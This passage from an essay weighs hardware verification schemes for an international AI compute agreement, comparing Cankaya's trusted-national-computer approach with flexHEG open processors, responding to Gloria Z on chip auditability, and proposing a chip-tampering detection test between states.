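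That history counts heavily against a mutually trusted GPU, but less against a small open processor. One of Cankaya's own examples, CIVET, inspected nuclear warheads using jointly developed software on simple hardware, and gave inspectors only a yes or no. But flexHEG's processor would have to do far more than CIVET. It would need to keep up with a fast network link, analyse AI workloads and repeat some of the calculations, and each added task gives a state more places to hide a weakness.

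Cankaya's system also needs more trust than its name suggests. Each state must be able to trust its own computers, and Cankaya concedes that even this can take national security agencies years. Both states must also trust the guards and the installation. But a state can choose its own suppliers and replace a suspect computer without redesigning an AI chip. I think this is the better option for an agreement in the next few years, if a working system survives serious attempts to break it.

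Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem for this kind of monitoring, but is more optimistic about solving it. The main argument is that security components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public, as encryption methods and the Linux kernel did. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can compile published software but very few organisations can manufacture an advanced chip. Chromebooks show that an open root of trust can succeed commercially, but not that a rival state could verify what the factory made.

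Gloria Z accepts that factories remain opaque, and adds that letting an auditor inspect them only moves the trust to the auditor. That may be little improvement for a private customer, but a state can send its own auditors and so would be trusting itself. Its auditors would still have to be able to find what a rival has hidden, and the states could test this before signing an agreement. Each could secretly alter some chips in a large batch, give the batch to the other's laboratory, and see how many of the altered chips the laboratory found.
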